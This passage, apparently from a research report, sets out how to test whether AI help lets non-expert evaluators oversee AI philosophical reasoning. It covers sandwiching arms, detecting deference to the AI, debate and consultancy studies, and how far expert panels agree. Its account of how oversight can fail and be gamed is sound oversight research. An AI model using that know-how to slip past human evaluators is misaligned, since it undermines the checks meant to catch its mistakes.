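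The specialists rate every item separately, without AI help, on the same scale as the evaluators, and write down their main reason for each rating. They can then discuss the items and rate them again, but the tester should keep the first ratings, because discussion can lead a group away from the right answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with groups of judges, some human and some AI. In groups of similar judges, minorities abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The opposite happened in diverse groups.

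Nobody who has seen the panel's verdicts should write the evaluators' instructions or the AI's prompts. The items should also be unpublished, because an AI trained on the panel's ratings could pass them on to the evaluators.

### The four arms and the gap between them

The tester compares scores across four conditions, called arms. Scoring is easiest if each item is a pair of critiques and the judge picks the stronger one. A judge's score is then the share of pairs on which they agree with the panel's majority, and guessing gives 0.50. The scores below are invented.

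| Arm | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator alone | Evaluators judge the pairs without help | 0.60 |
| AI alone | The AI judges the pairs and nobody reviews its choices | 0.72 |
| Evaluator with AI | Evaluators judge the pairs with the chosen type of help | 0.72 |
| Expert against the rest | Each specialist's choices face the majority of the other specialists | 0.80 |

The share of the gap closed is how far the help moves evaluators from their unaided score towards the experts' score:

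share of gap closed = (assisted − unaided) / (expert − unaided)

If evaluators score 0.60 without AI help and 0.72 with it, and experts score 0.80, the help closes (0.72 − 0.60) / (0.80 − 0.60), or 60 per cent, of the gap between unassisted evaluators and experts. The formula uses the experts' actual score rather than a perfect 1 because specialists disagree, and nobody could match a divided panel every time. A negative result means that the help made evaluators worse.

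The percentage of the gap that assisted evaluators close becomes erratic when experts barely outscore unaided evaluators. If the unaided score is 0.60 and the expert score is 0.64, an assisted score of 0.63 closes 75 per cent of the gap. If the experts had scored 0.62, the same assisted score would have closed 150 per cent. A small panel's score could easily differ by that much by chance, so testers should publish all three scores along with the percentage.

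The expert arm scores each specialist against the majority view of the others, because a panel that included her own vote would agree with her too often. With six specialists, the other five cannot tie. Testers should score the evaluators and the AI against the same six groups of five, so that everyone is held to the same standard. They should drop any pair of critiques on which the specialists split three to three, because each specialist then disagrees with three of her five colleagues and all six score zero, whereas tossing a coin would score a half on average.

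To compare the evaluators' assisted and unaided scores, the tester can divide the pairs into two sets. Half the evaluators get AI help with the first set and half with the second. Asking for a judgment before the help and another after it requires fewer pairs. But people may not try hard the first time if they know that help is coming, and some will stick to their first answer just because they gave it.

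### Telling evaluation from deference

In the table, the AI alone scores 0.72, the same as the evaluators who had its help. Those evaluators could have closed 60 per cent of the gap by copying the AI's choices without reading the critiques. To find out whether they did, the tester has to look separately at the pairs on which the AI was wrong. Here are two imaginary evaluators who each judged 100 pairs with the AI's help.

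| Evaluator | Right when the AI was right (72 pairs) | Right when the AI was wrong (28 pairs) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| Emil | 58 | 14 | 72 |

Dina copied all of the AI's choices. Emil rejected half of its wrong choices and about 19 per cent of its right ones, which gives him a d′ of 0.86 for telling bad advice from good. They have the same total and closed the same share of the gap.

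A test therefore needs plenty of items that the AI gets wrong. Critique 1, which misled Claude Opus 4, would be a good one. If an AI agrees with the panel on 95 per cent of items, a random sample of 100 would contain only about five of its mistakes, so the tester has to search for more. With these added, the total score no longer measures how often an evaluator would match the panel in ordinary work. Suppose the AI is right on 90 per cent of the pairs that come up in ordinary work. If Emil goes on accepting and rejecting its advice at the same rates, he will be right 77.5 per cent of the time, and Dina will be right 90 per cent of the time. An organisation that wanted only the most matches with the panel should prefer Dina, or do without an evaluator. But Dina would never catch the AI's mistakes, and catching them is usually the reason for having a person check it.

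People can also beat both the AI and their own unaided score without assessing any of the AI's reasoning. An evaluator who knows the answer to 40 pairs out of 100 and guesses on the rest will get about 70 right. If the AI is right on 65 per cent of pairs, whether or not she knows the answer, she can get about 79 right (40 + 39) by answering those 40 herself and copying the AI on the other 60.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues suggest in *Confirmation bias* (2025) that something like this helped Bowman's participants. They reanalysed the transcripts and found that participants who answered an exam question correctly had sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when participants sent none. If the gains had come from cross-examining the chatbot, longer conversations should have led to more correct answers. The evidence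 is not conclusive, since hard questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. There was no such pattern in the story task, where participants couldn't know the answers in advance, so the strategy does not explain the gains there.

Evaluators can answer the questions they know and defer to the AI on the rest, but this strategy works less well as questions get harder. An evaluator who knows none of the answers gets the AI's score. Testers can look for this strategy by asking evaluators how confident they are before giving them any help. If evaluators score the same as the AI on the pairs where they began unsure, they have probably deferred to it.

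### Studies in which the AI gave its own answer

Any elaborate form of AI help has to work better than simple consultation, in which people ask the AI what it thinks. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) calls this open consultancy when the AI chooses which answer to argue for, although the judges in that study were AI models.

In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, 192 participants from an online platform each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. They could question GPT-3.5, which had chosen the right answer to exactly three of each person's four questions. Half also read the AI's arguments for both answers before they began.

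Unaided participants were right 55 per cent of the time. Those who only chatted with the AI reached 69 per cent, and those who also read the two arguments reached 73 per cent. Neither group beat the AI's 75 per cent. If we treat the answer key as an expert who is never wrong, the group with the arguments closed 40 per cent of the gap between unaided participants and the expert, but copying the AI would have closed 44 per cent. The arguments did not clearly improve overall accuracy over chatting alone. They did help on questions the AI had got wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. People who read the arguments gave less accurate probabilities for their final answers.

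A tester should record what the AI tells each evaluator, and not just count the mistakes it made before the test, because a chatbot may give different verdicts on the same critique to different people. The transcripts include 72 conversations in which the participant was right although the AI had given the wrong answer before the experiment. In 20 of these, the AI supported the right answer during the conversation and did not later contradict itself, so the participant may only have agreed with it. In 40 others, participants drew contradictions out of the AI, combined what it told them in different replies, or both.

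The second experiment, which the 2026 conference version of *Confirmation Bias* treats as the main one, gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK answered 48 questions. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. They knew that its answers were usually, but not always, right. Half also got a list of questions from the AI meant to guide their research.

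The guided group was right 73 per cent of the time and the other group 74 per cent, so guidance did not improve on simple consultation. Neither group was more accurate than the AI, which was again right on 75 per cent of the questions. Participants were more likely to follow the AI when it was right than when it was wrong. But on average, their research made them more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as support. One participant, who found no evidence against a wrong answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

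The guidance was partly to blame. Experts reviewed the AI's suggestions for the twelve questions it had answered wrongly, and thought that only 39 per cent of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Although each participant did about 16 hours of research, all the experiment's evidence on catching the AI's mistakes comes from those same twelve questions. Recruiting more people would not have fixed that. A philosophical version would need more items on which the AI is wrong, even if fewer people took part.

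Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any form of assisted oversight had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model. They caution that their experiments tested only simple forms of help and provide little evidence about debates with several turns. Recchia also worked with Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues on *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

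Google DeepMind researchers had more success by changing which items people judged. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Careful raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. In the first experiment, 475 people checked sentences without AI help and were right 75.1 per cent of the time. Taking the majority answer for each sentence raised accuracy to 80.6 per cent. An AI fact-checker reached 87.7 per cent.

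The AI fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and Jain and colleagues used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62 per cent or lower, the fact-checker was right 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for the human majority. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the fact-checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The researchers chose the 62 per cent cut-off because it worked well on these sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

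They then tried ten forms of AI help on the difficult sentences, those the AI was unsure about. The best, which showed people search results and quotations but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, brought overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent. It beat showing the AI's verdict and confidence, the form closest to simple consultation, which made people rely on the AI too much. But as raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed a verdict made them worse. A test of new evaluators may therefore be a poor guide to how much help they will need after a month in the job.

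### Studies in which the AI argued an assigned side

Most human studies of debate compare it with a different kind of consultation, in which the experimenters assign the AI a side that is wrong half the time. This provides many wrong answers to study, but someone who copies the AI will be right only half the time.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged factual claims about the disease after three rounds of either debate between two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or consultation with one copy arguing an assigned side. Across 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultation left it almost unchanged (61.4 per cent before, 60.0 after). Most of debate's advantage came from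 people with mainstream views, whom the lone consultant often misled. Among sceptics, accuracy was only 4.7 points higher after debate than after consultation, a difference that could be due to chance. People's stated confidence also matched the truth better after debates. In the published version, Rahman and colleagues add claims about climate change and report that debate beat consultation by 4 to 10 per cent across the two subjects.

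Debate clearly beat this kind of consultation, but it might not have beaten an AI that was free to give its own answer. Judging by the figures, people were right in about 84 per cent of the sessions in which the consultant argued for the truth and 37 per cent of those in which it did not. If the consultant had been right three times in four, like Recchia's chatbot, and people had responded in the same way, they would have been right about 72 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with debate.

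Carro and colleagues ran a newer study with 507 people, each of whom made one judgment. The judgments concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and the experimenters arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic. The AI was Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultation with an assigned side left it at about 50 per cent. Debate again did better, but the debate group started about ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final score was not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also weighted and combined the votes of groups of judges. These groups had the best result, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

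Instructions can also bias the comparison. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used AI models as judges and compared debate with consultation, in which the judge hears from a single adviser. When a smaller model judged under instructions that urged scepticism, debate beat consultation by 0.140 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. With a larger model and plainer instructions, the lead was 0.019, almost entirely because judging improved under consultation. Human evaluators may react differently, but a tester who warns them to distrust a lone adviser could make debate look more useful than it is.

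A philosophical test should therefore include an arm in which the AI isn't assigned a side and gives evaluators its own view of each critique. If a debate or an AI critic doesn't improve on the results of that arm, it isn't worth the extra time.

### When the standard is a panel's opinion

All of these studies had answer keys based on facts, whereas a panel can show only that the AI disagrees with specialists, who may sometimes have missed something the AI noticed. Whether to use a panel as the standard at all depends partly on how much its members agree. The tester can still check individual disagreements by having the specialists read the AI's reasoning on those items after recording their own verdicts. The tester counts an item as the AI's mistake only if most of the specialists identify roughly the same flaw in its reasoning. Critique 1 would probably meet this requirement, because the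 slip in Claude Opus 4's reasoning is easy to identify. If the AI's reasoning changes the specialists' minds, the item can't be used to detect deference. The change doesn't prove that the AI was right, however, since specialists can also fall for a persuasive argument.

Evaluators can also match a panel by finding out what philosophers think. An evaluator could ask the AI whether most specialists would accept Critique 1, get an accurate forecast, and give the right answer without understanding the argument. This defeats the purpose of the test, although looking up the answer is a reasonable way to check a claim in a factual study. The tester can tell the AI not to report professional opinion and search the transcripts for places where it did. Evaluators should also explain their verdicts in their own words, and graders can mark the explanations as they would for planted flaws. An evaluator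 could still paraphrase the AI's explanation. To test whether she understood it, the tester can give her a new argument with the same fault to judge without help.

The kind of help that worked best for Jain and colleagues has no exact equivalent in philosophy. A fact-checker can show a quotation and leave the reader to decide what it proves. For Critique 1, an AI could show the sentence about Tom and the flat earth and ask whether someone who accepts it must think that the earth is flat. This is less leading than a verdict, but choosing that example requires already having found the fault. Testers could vary the level of help, from definitions of terms to parallel examples to full objections, and see at which level evaluators begin to adopt the AI's mistakes.

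Debate is harder to adapt. In a factual debate, one side defends a falsehood, and the method depends on that being harder than defending the truth. If two AIs debate whether Hume's thesis is true, nobody knows which side is defending the falsehood. The debaters should instead argue over a narrower question that the panel can answer, such as whether Critique 3 is stronger than Critique 1. Even then, we don't know whether debate would help. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) warns that debate might work differently on ethical and political questions. The judges in that study also began with no strong opinions, whereas philosophers usually have some.

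On moral questions, an evaluator can move closer to the panel just by adopting its values. Suppose a critique says that a policy is wrong because it breaks a promise, and most of the panel are consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results. They may rate the critique low, and an evaluator who thinks promises matter in themselves will lose marks for rating it high. If the AI talks her out of that view, her score improves, though she may be no better at judging arguments. To avoid this, the tester can put specialists with opposing commitments on the panel and keep only the items that both sides rate alike. Cooper and colleagues' raters agreed in this way about one critique, but a test would need dozens of such items.

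## How far expert philosophers agree

A panel of specialists can serve as a standard only if a second panel of equally good philosophers would give the same verdicts. Otherwise, an evaluator who disagrees with the first panel may not have made a mistake. The most direct evidence comes from the dataset that supplied the Aunt Dahlia example, because several people rated some of its critiques under the same instructions.

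### How Cooper and colleagues rated critiques

The dataset contains 951 rated critiques of 442 position texts on ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory (the theory of rational choice), politics and AI safety. Cooper and colleagues adapted 168 position texts from books, 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums, and 41 from volunteers' philosophy coursework. AI models wrote 478 of the critiques. The researchers chose many of these to be hard to judge. They generated a large number, had their best AI judges rate them all, and picked from those the judges disagreed on.

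Emery Cooper gave 946 of the 1,458 ratings, Caspar Oesterheld gave 211, and four other people gave between 25 and 130 each. Most critiques therefore have only one person's rating, and the evidence about agreement comes from the minority that several people rated. Rating a short item took about 5 to 15 minutes.

Each rating consists of seven scores from 0 to 1.

- Centrality is how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
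- Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true.
- Clarity is how well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means.
- Dead weight is the proportion that contributes nothing to the criticism.
- Single issue is whether the critique sticks to one objection.
- Overall is how good the critique is, all things considered.

A critique can be correct and still score 0 for strength. If a position recommends a policy, a critique that says only that policies can have downsides scores 0 because anyone defending the policy already knows that. A critique of dualism that says only that most philosophers reject it also scores 0, because the rubric gives no credit for appeals to authority.

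Cooper and colleagues multiply strength by centrality because raters often agree about how much a critique damages a position but divide the damage differently between the two scores. For example, one position is that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is good partly because voters can be honest without thinking strategically. The critique is that they still have to think strategically about where to draw the line between candidates they vote for and those they don't. One rater gave the critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, so both thought the critique refuted about a third of the position. Raters start from this product when they choose the overall score, then adjust it for insight, clarity and errors.

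### Measuring how far apart two people's ratings are

Cooper and colleagues' first measure, the weighted pairwise ranking error, assesses only the order in which someone ranks critiques of the same position. Suppose an expert gives critiques A, B and C overall scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and an evaluator gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2.

| Pair | Gap between the expert's scores | Evaluator's order | Error |
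|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | Reversed | 0.4 |
| A and C | 0.8 | Same | 0 |
| B and C | 0.4 | Same | 0 |

The evaluator's error on this position is the average of the last column, 0.13. If she had given A and B equal scores, her error on that pair would have been half the gap, 0.2, and her average would have been 0.07. Because errors are weighted by the gap, reversing two critiques the expert scored at 0.45 and 0.43 counts as an error of only 0.02. That seems right, since the expert might reverse them herself on another day.

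Errors on this scale look small even for bad judges. Random ratings had an error of 0.173 on the dataset, and GPT-5, the best of the 2025 models that Cooper and colleagues tested, had an error of 0.080. A tester who uses the measure should therefore publish the error for random ratings next to the evaluators' errors.

The ranking error doesn't measure how harshly an evaluator scores. An evaluator who gave A, B and C 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would have no ranking error. The second measure compares the scores themselves, and half of it is the difference between the evaluator's and the expert's overall scores. The rest is a weighted sum of the other differences, with a weight of 0.2 for the product of strength and centrality, 0.1 each for clarity and correctness, and 0.05 each for dead weight and single issue. If the expert gives a critique less than 0.5 for clarity, the measure uses only the clarity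 and overall scores, weighted equally. On this measure, Claude Opus 4's rating of the first Aunt Dahlia critique was 0.73 away from Cooper's.

If evaluators are judged by differences between raw scores, one who had learned only that most of the critiques were weak would look competent. The average overall score in the dataset is a little over 0.3, and only a few leading models had a lower mean squared error than a judge who gave every critique that average. Ranking error is a better test of whether an evaluator can tell stronger critiques from weaker ones, but differences between raw scores are more useful for checking whether specialists mean the same thing by a score.

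### The rating test

Cooper and colleagues had six people rate critiques of 19 positions to find out how closely they agreed. Four people rated all 52 critiques, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23, and none of them saw the others' ratings first. The raters then discussed the critiques for seven or eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were supposed to change a rating only for a reason to do with the argument, not because others disagreed.

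Before the discussion, the raters' average distance from the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 on the second measure. Afterwards it ranged from 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's distance was 0.169.

This comparison favors the human raters, because each rater's own scores are part of the final average and GPT-5's are not. Comparing each rater's scores with Cooper's first ratings avoids this problem. On 209 critiques, Oesterheld's ratings differed from hers by 0.139 and GPT-5's by 0.208. Two other raters differed from her by 0.159 and 0.151, compared with 0.204 and 0.211 for GPT-5 on the same critiques. The human raters therefore agreed with one another more than GPT-5 agreed with them, but the gap was modest, and newer models may have closed it.

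Some of the convergence probably did not require discussion. Cooper reviewed most of her ratings before she saw anyone else's, and her distance from the eventual average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult AI judgments during this review but felt they added little. A panel with no time for long meetings could at least rate everything twice.

Most of the large initial disagreements were about how to read the texts, or how much detail a critique needs before it counts as a refutation. After discussion, the raters' scores were within 0.3 of each other in the vast majority of these cases, but three disagreements stayed large. In one of the three, the raters still found each other's readings of the text implausible.

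Another concerned the claim that poverty does not make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Both live under the same constraint, so it seems odd to call only the second unfree. Four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, depending largely on how compelling they found the comparison.

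The last case involved a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether anyone making the proposal would already have taken that objection into account.

Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. All six raters were connected with one project, whose members also wrote some of the critiques, and one position text is a blog post by Oesterheld. People who work together probably share assumptions about what makes a good argument. The raters could not see who or what had written each critique, but it was often obvious when the writer was an AI. If they all disliked the AI's style, that would have looked like agreement about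 quality.

### Referees and conference committees

Journal and grant referees are a much larger and more varied group. Research on them has mostly excluded philosophy, and the closest figures cover the humanities and social sciences together. Lee (2012), in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, collects estimates of single-rater reliability, the share of the variation in individual ratings that comes from differences between the submissions. The share is 1 when referees agree perfectly and 0 when their ratings are unrelated.

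Agreement between reviewers of proposals to the Australian Research Council was 0.21 in the social sciences and humanities and 0.19 in the physical sciences, so agreement can be low in laboratory subjects too. In 2010, Bornmann and colleagues pooled 48 studies of referees and found average agreement of about 0.34, according to *Reviewer Archetypes*. Agreement between people who mark essays is about 0.6.

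The Australian referees did not agree more when they judged one aspect at a time. Reliability was 0.17 for originality, 0.15 for methodology and 0.16 for scientific or theoretical merit. This counts somewhat against Cooper and colleagues' view that single aspects can be easier to judge, although "originality" is much vaguer than anything in their rubric.

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice measured how often two committees disagree about the same papers. In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence sent about 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, an experiment described in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat in 2021 with 882 papers. The two committees made opposite decisions on 23.0 per cent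 of them, compared with the 35.1 per cent expected if each had accepted the same number of papers at random. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6 per cent.

Some of those papers were borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted near misses as agreement, the rate of disagreement fell to 16.0 per cent. But the committees also disagreed about which papers were best. One picked 29 for special presentation and the other picked 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

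In the 2021 experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely changed, from 0.575 when reviews first came out to 0.586 after the authors had replied and the reviewers had talked. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. Cooper's raters converged on their verdicts within a single group, and a second group might have reached different ones. A tester who wants to know whether discussion improves a panel's verdicts needs two panels that discuss the same items separately.

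A tester with only one panel can still estimate how much two panels would disagree. *The Review Lottery* (2026) did this by simulating pairs of committees using reviews from another machine-learning conference, ICLR. When each committee had three reviewers, the simulated rate of disagreement for 2021 matched the rate at NeurIPS.

Referees may disagree so much because they notice different things. Lee cites a study of more than 400 reviews of psychology papers in which two referees of the same paper rarely made the same criticism. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, found that a second human referee raised only about a quarter of the points the first had raised. Two referees can each find a real fault and still give very different scores if one fault is worse than the other.

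For this reason, Wray (2025), in *Is the Lack of Inter-referee Reliability a Threat ...?*, argues that low agreement does not discredit peer review, which he thinks is effective at finding mistakes. However, the *BMJ* reviewers missed most of the planted errors, which suggests that individual referees are less effective at this. When a test item is a single critique, everyone judges the same objection, so specialists should agree more than referees do about whole papers.

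Reviewers also differ in harshness. *reproducible peer review* summarises a study by Rothwell and Martyn in which panels of 14 or 16 reviewers rated conference abstracts. Differences between the abstracts explained 11 to 15 per cent of the variation in scores, and differences between the reviewers explained 27 to 32 per cent. If all the specialists rate the same items, a tester can remove much of the variation due to harshness by subtracting each specialist's average before combining the ratings.

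### Order and framing effects on philosophers

Specialists can also agree because the same irrelevant factor has influenced them all. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested professional philosophers on the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people but one other person will die as a result. They also used a version of a scenario by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. In the original, a programme that saves 200 of them is the same as one under which 400 die, but people like it better when it is described as saving 200.

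The philosophers were no less susceptible than academics from other fields to the effects of the cases' wording and order on their answers. Making them wait and consider other versions of the case did not reduce these effects, and neither did expertise on the issues in question.

These results damaged the expertise defence. Earlier studies had shown that irrelevant factors influence ordinary people's intuitions about philosophical cases, and some philosophers had replied that training protects professionals. Tobia et al. point out that this defence requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better. There is little evidence that they are better. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011) found that extraverts were more inclined to think that free will is compatible with determinism, even among people with verified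 knowledge of the free will debate. A later study, discussed by its researchers in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested ethicists for five biases. The ethicists showed some of them, but in some cases had a slight advantage over laypeople.

A more modest defence is that philosophers are experts at evaluating arguments, even if their intuitions are unreliable. The studies above don't settle this, because they tested verdicts on cases, not judgements about whether an objection refutes an argument. Recognising that a premise only reports a belief requires no moral intuition. But the critique about the person born without legs works only if the reader shares an intuition, so the experiments give reason for caution about expert judgements of it.

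The tester can guard against order effects by shuffling the items separately for each specialist, so that any effect shows up as disagreement the tester can measure, rather than as agreement caused by a shared order. Cooper and colleagues' rating test used a fixed order of critiques, which could have made the raters look slightly more consistent than they were. For items that rest on an imagined case, the tester can also give half the panel a reworded version and drop the item if the verdict changes.

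### Panel size and the agreement ceiling

Averaging several specialists' ratings cancels out some of their personal error. Suppose that 30 per cent of the variation in one specialist's ratings comes from the quality of the items and 70 per cent from personal error. If eight specialists' errors are independent, averaging their ratings leaves the variation from quality at 0.30 and reduces the variation from error to 0.70 / 8, or 0.0875. The reliability of the average is then 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.0875), or about 0.77.

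The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same result for a panel of any size k, where r is the reliability of one rater:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Panel size | r = 0.21 | r = 0.30 | r = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The Australian grant panels had about four reviewers per proposal, and Lee gives their combined reliability as about 0.47, close to what the formula predicts. Cooper and colleagues' distances do not convert directly into r, so a tester needs a pilot to learn which column applies. Four philosophers may be enough if they judge single critiques about as consistently as people mark essays, but even eight is rather few if their consistency is closer to that of referees.

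A panel's average contains some error whatever the panel's size, so even a perfect judge of quality could not expect to match it exactly. The highest correlation such a judge could expect with the average, called the agreement ceiling, is the square root of the average's reliability. With eight specialists and r = 0.30, the ceiling is 0.88. With one specialist it is only 0.55, so using one expert as the standard would make a perfect judge look mediocre.

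The ceiling is much higher than a typical specialist's score. In the same example, one more specialist's ratings would correlate at about 0.48 with the average of the eight, because her own ratings contain so much error. An evaluator who reached 0.60 would outperform most of the profession on this test but still be well below the ceiling. The tester should report both the ceiling and the typical specialist's score, since the expert arm of a sandwiching study measures only the specialist's score.

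When specialists choose the better of two items, their disagreement limits how often any judge can be expected to match them. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61.0 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. If every pair were equally hard, each reviewer would have picked the better paper about 73 per cent of the time. A judge who was always right would therefore match a single reviewer on about 73 per cent of pairs and the majority of five reviewers on about 88 per cent.

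Reliability also depends on which items the panel rates. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) responds to a study that found no reliability among reviewers of top-quality grant proposals. When every item is good, reviewers have little difference in quality to detect. If the quality part of the variation in the example above fell from 0.30 to 0.05 and the error stayed the same, r would drop to about 0.07, although the specialists would be judging as well as before. Adding very bad critiques to the test would raise r. The pilot items should therefore vary in quality as much as the test items do, and no more.

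### Panels from rival traditions

The Spearman–Brown formula counts anything the raters have in common as quality, including a shared prejudice. *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy* (Katzav and Vaesen, 2017) describes a possible case at the journal *Mind*. G. E. Moore became its editor in 1921 and decided more or less alone what it published. British idealism, which holds that reality is ultimately mind-like, remained an active school until at least the 1950s. Yet from 1926 until at least 1940, *Mind* published only three full-length papers in favour of one of idealism's two main forms and none in favour of the other. A panel of the journal's regular contributors in 1935 would probably have agreed closely that idealist arguments were weak, but their agreement would have been little evidence of the arguments' quality.

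A mixed panel can be better even though its members agree less. For example, suppose that 30 per cent of the variation in a specialist's ratings comes from quality, 20 per cent from tastes she shares with others in her tradition, and 50 per cent from personal error. Suppose also that the two traditions' tastes are unrelated.

| Panel of eight | Reliability according to the formula | Share of the average that is really quality |
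|---|---|---|
| All from one tradition | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Four from each tradition | 0.83 | 0.65 |

A tester who looked only at reliability would choose the worse panel. A mixed panel also lets the tester compare agreement within each tradition with agreement between traditions. A large difference means that much of the agreement within traditions comes from shared tastes.

Lee questions whether there is a single scale of quality for specialists to detect. Drawing on Thomas Kuhn's work on how scientists choose between theories, she argues that two experts can both value originality and reasonably disagree about whether a paper has it, because they differ about what matters in the field. If that is right, some of what the example treats as taste is legitimate judgment, and averaging hides it. Katzav and Vaesen go further, arguing that no approach to philosophy has an established record of answering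 its questions correctly, so there is no good case for making the dominant approach the only standard for judging work.

Still, the members of a panel have to be able to understand one another's work. Katzav and Vaesen suggest that mainstream philosophers call writing clear partly because other mainstream philosophers find it easy to understand. A specialist from a distant tradition might score a critique low only because its terms were unfamiliar. For most tests, it makes more sense to mix people who share a vocabulary but disagree about the items' topic, such as consequentialists and their opponents for items on promising. Adding AI models to the panel would bring less variety than adding people. Kim and colleagues found that 21.0 per cent of pairs of criticisms from different AI reviewers overlapped, compared with 3.1 per cent for different human reviewers.

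### What to do with contested items

When specialists disagree about an item, the tester should find out why before dropping it. Their written reasons will often show that they read the text differently, as Cooper's raters did, in which case the tester can rewrite the item and have the panel rate it again. Small differences in the middle of the scale are probably noise. Cooper and colleagues sometimes discussed gaps of less than 0.3 there without finding a concrete reason for them.

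In Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They're Reviewing* (2023), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggests that journal referees ask whether most other experts would share their verdict or whether there is "significant room for reasonable disagreement". It could also help to ask specialists this about each test item. If they all predict agreement but then split, they have probably read the item in different ways or overlooked something. If they predicted the split, the disagreement is more likely to be philosophical.

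Items that involve real philosophical disagreement can stay in the test if evaluators are scored against the spread of specialists' verdicts. An evaluator choosing between two critiques can receive credit equal to the share of specialists who made the same choice. Suppose a panel of eight specialists splits 8–0, 6–2 and 5–3 on three pairs. An evaluator who always sides with the majority gets 1, 0.75 and 0.625, and the average of 0.79 is the highest score possible.

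If evaluators give ratings, the tester can choose to deduct marks only for scores outside the panel's range. On the critique about freedom, a score between 0.35 and 0.78 would lose nothing, and a score of 0.10 would lose 0.25, its distance from the bottom of the range. On the housing critique, the range is 0.13 to 0.70, so nearly any moderate score would lose nothing and the tester would learn little about who judges well. The tester can still use the item to detect overconfidence, because an evaluator who is 99 per cent sure of a verdict the specialists disagree about has probably missed something.

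Dropping every contested item would make the panel look more reliable and the evaluators look better, but it would leave mostly easy cases like the Aunt Dahlia argument. People who review an AI's ethical reasoning, however, will often face arguments that divide specialists. The tester should also set the rule for dropping items before seeing any evaluator's answers. Otherwise, if a favoured group does badly on an item, the tester can too easily decide that the item was unfair.

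## Predicting what experts will later conclude

Specialists who disagree about an argument today may agree after discussing it, or after ten years of published replies. A tester can ask evaluators to predict that later verdict and score them against it. Each evaluator reads an AI-written argument and states the probability that a named group, following a set procedure, will endorse the argument or a particular objection to it by a set date.

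The question has to be exact. For the Aunt Dahlia argument, the tester could ask, "On 1 June, ten philosophers who publish on Hume's thesis will discuss Critique 3 for an hour and then vote in secret on whether it refutes the argument. What is the probability that at least seven will say yes?" If the tester asked only whether philosophers will come to accept Critique 3, people could later disagree about whether they had.

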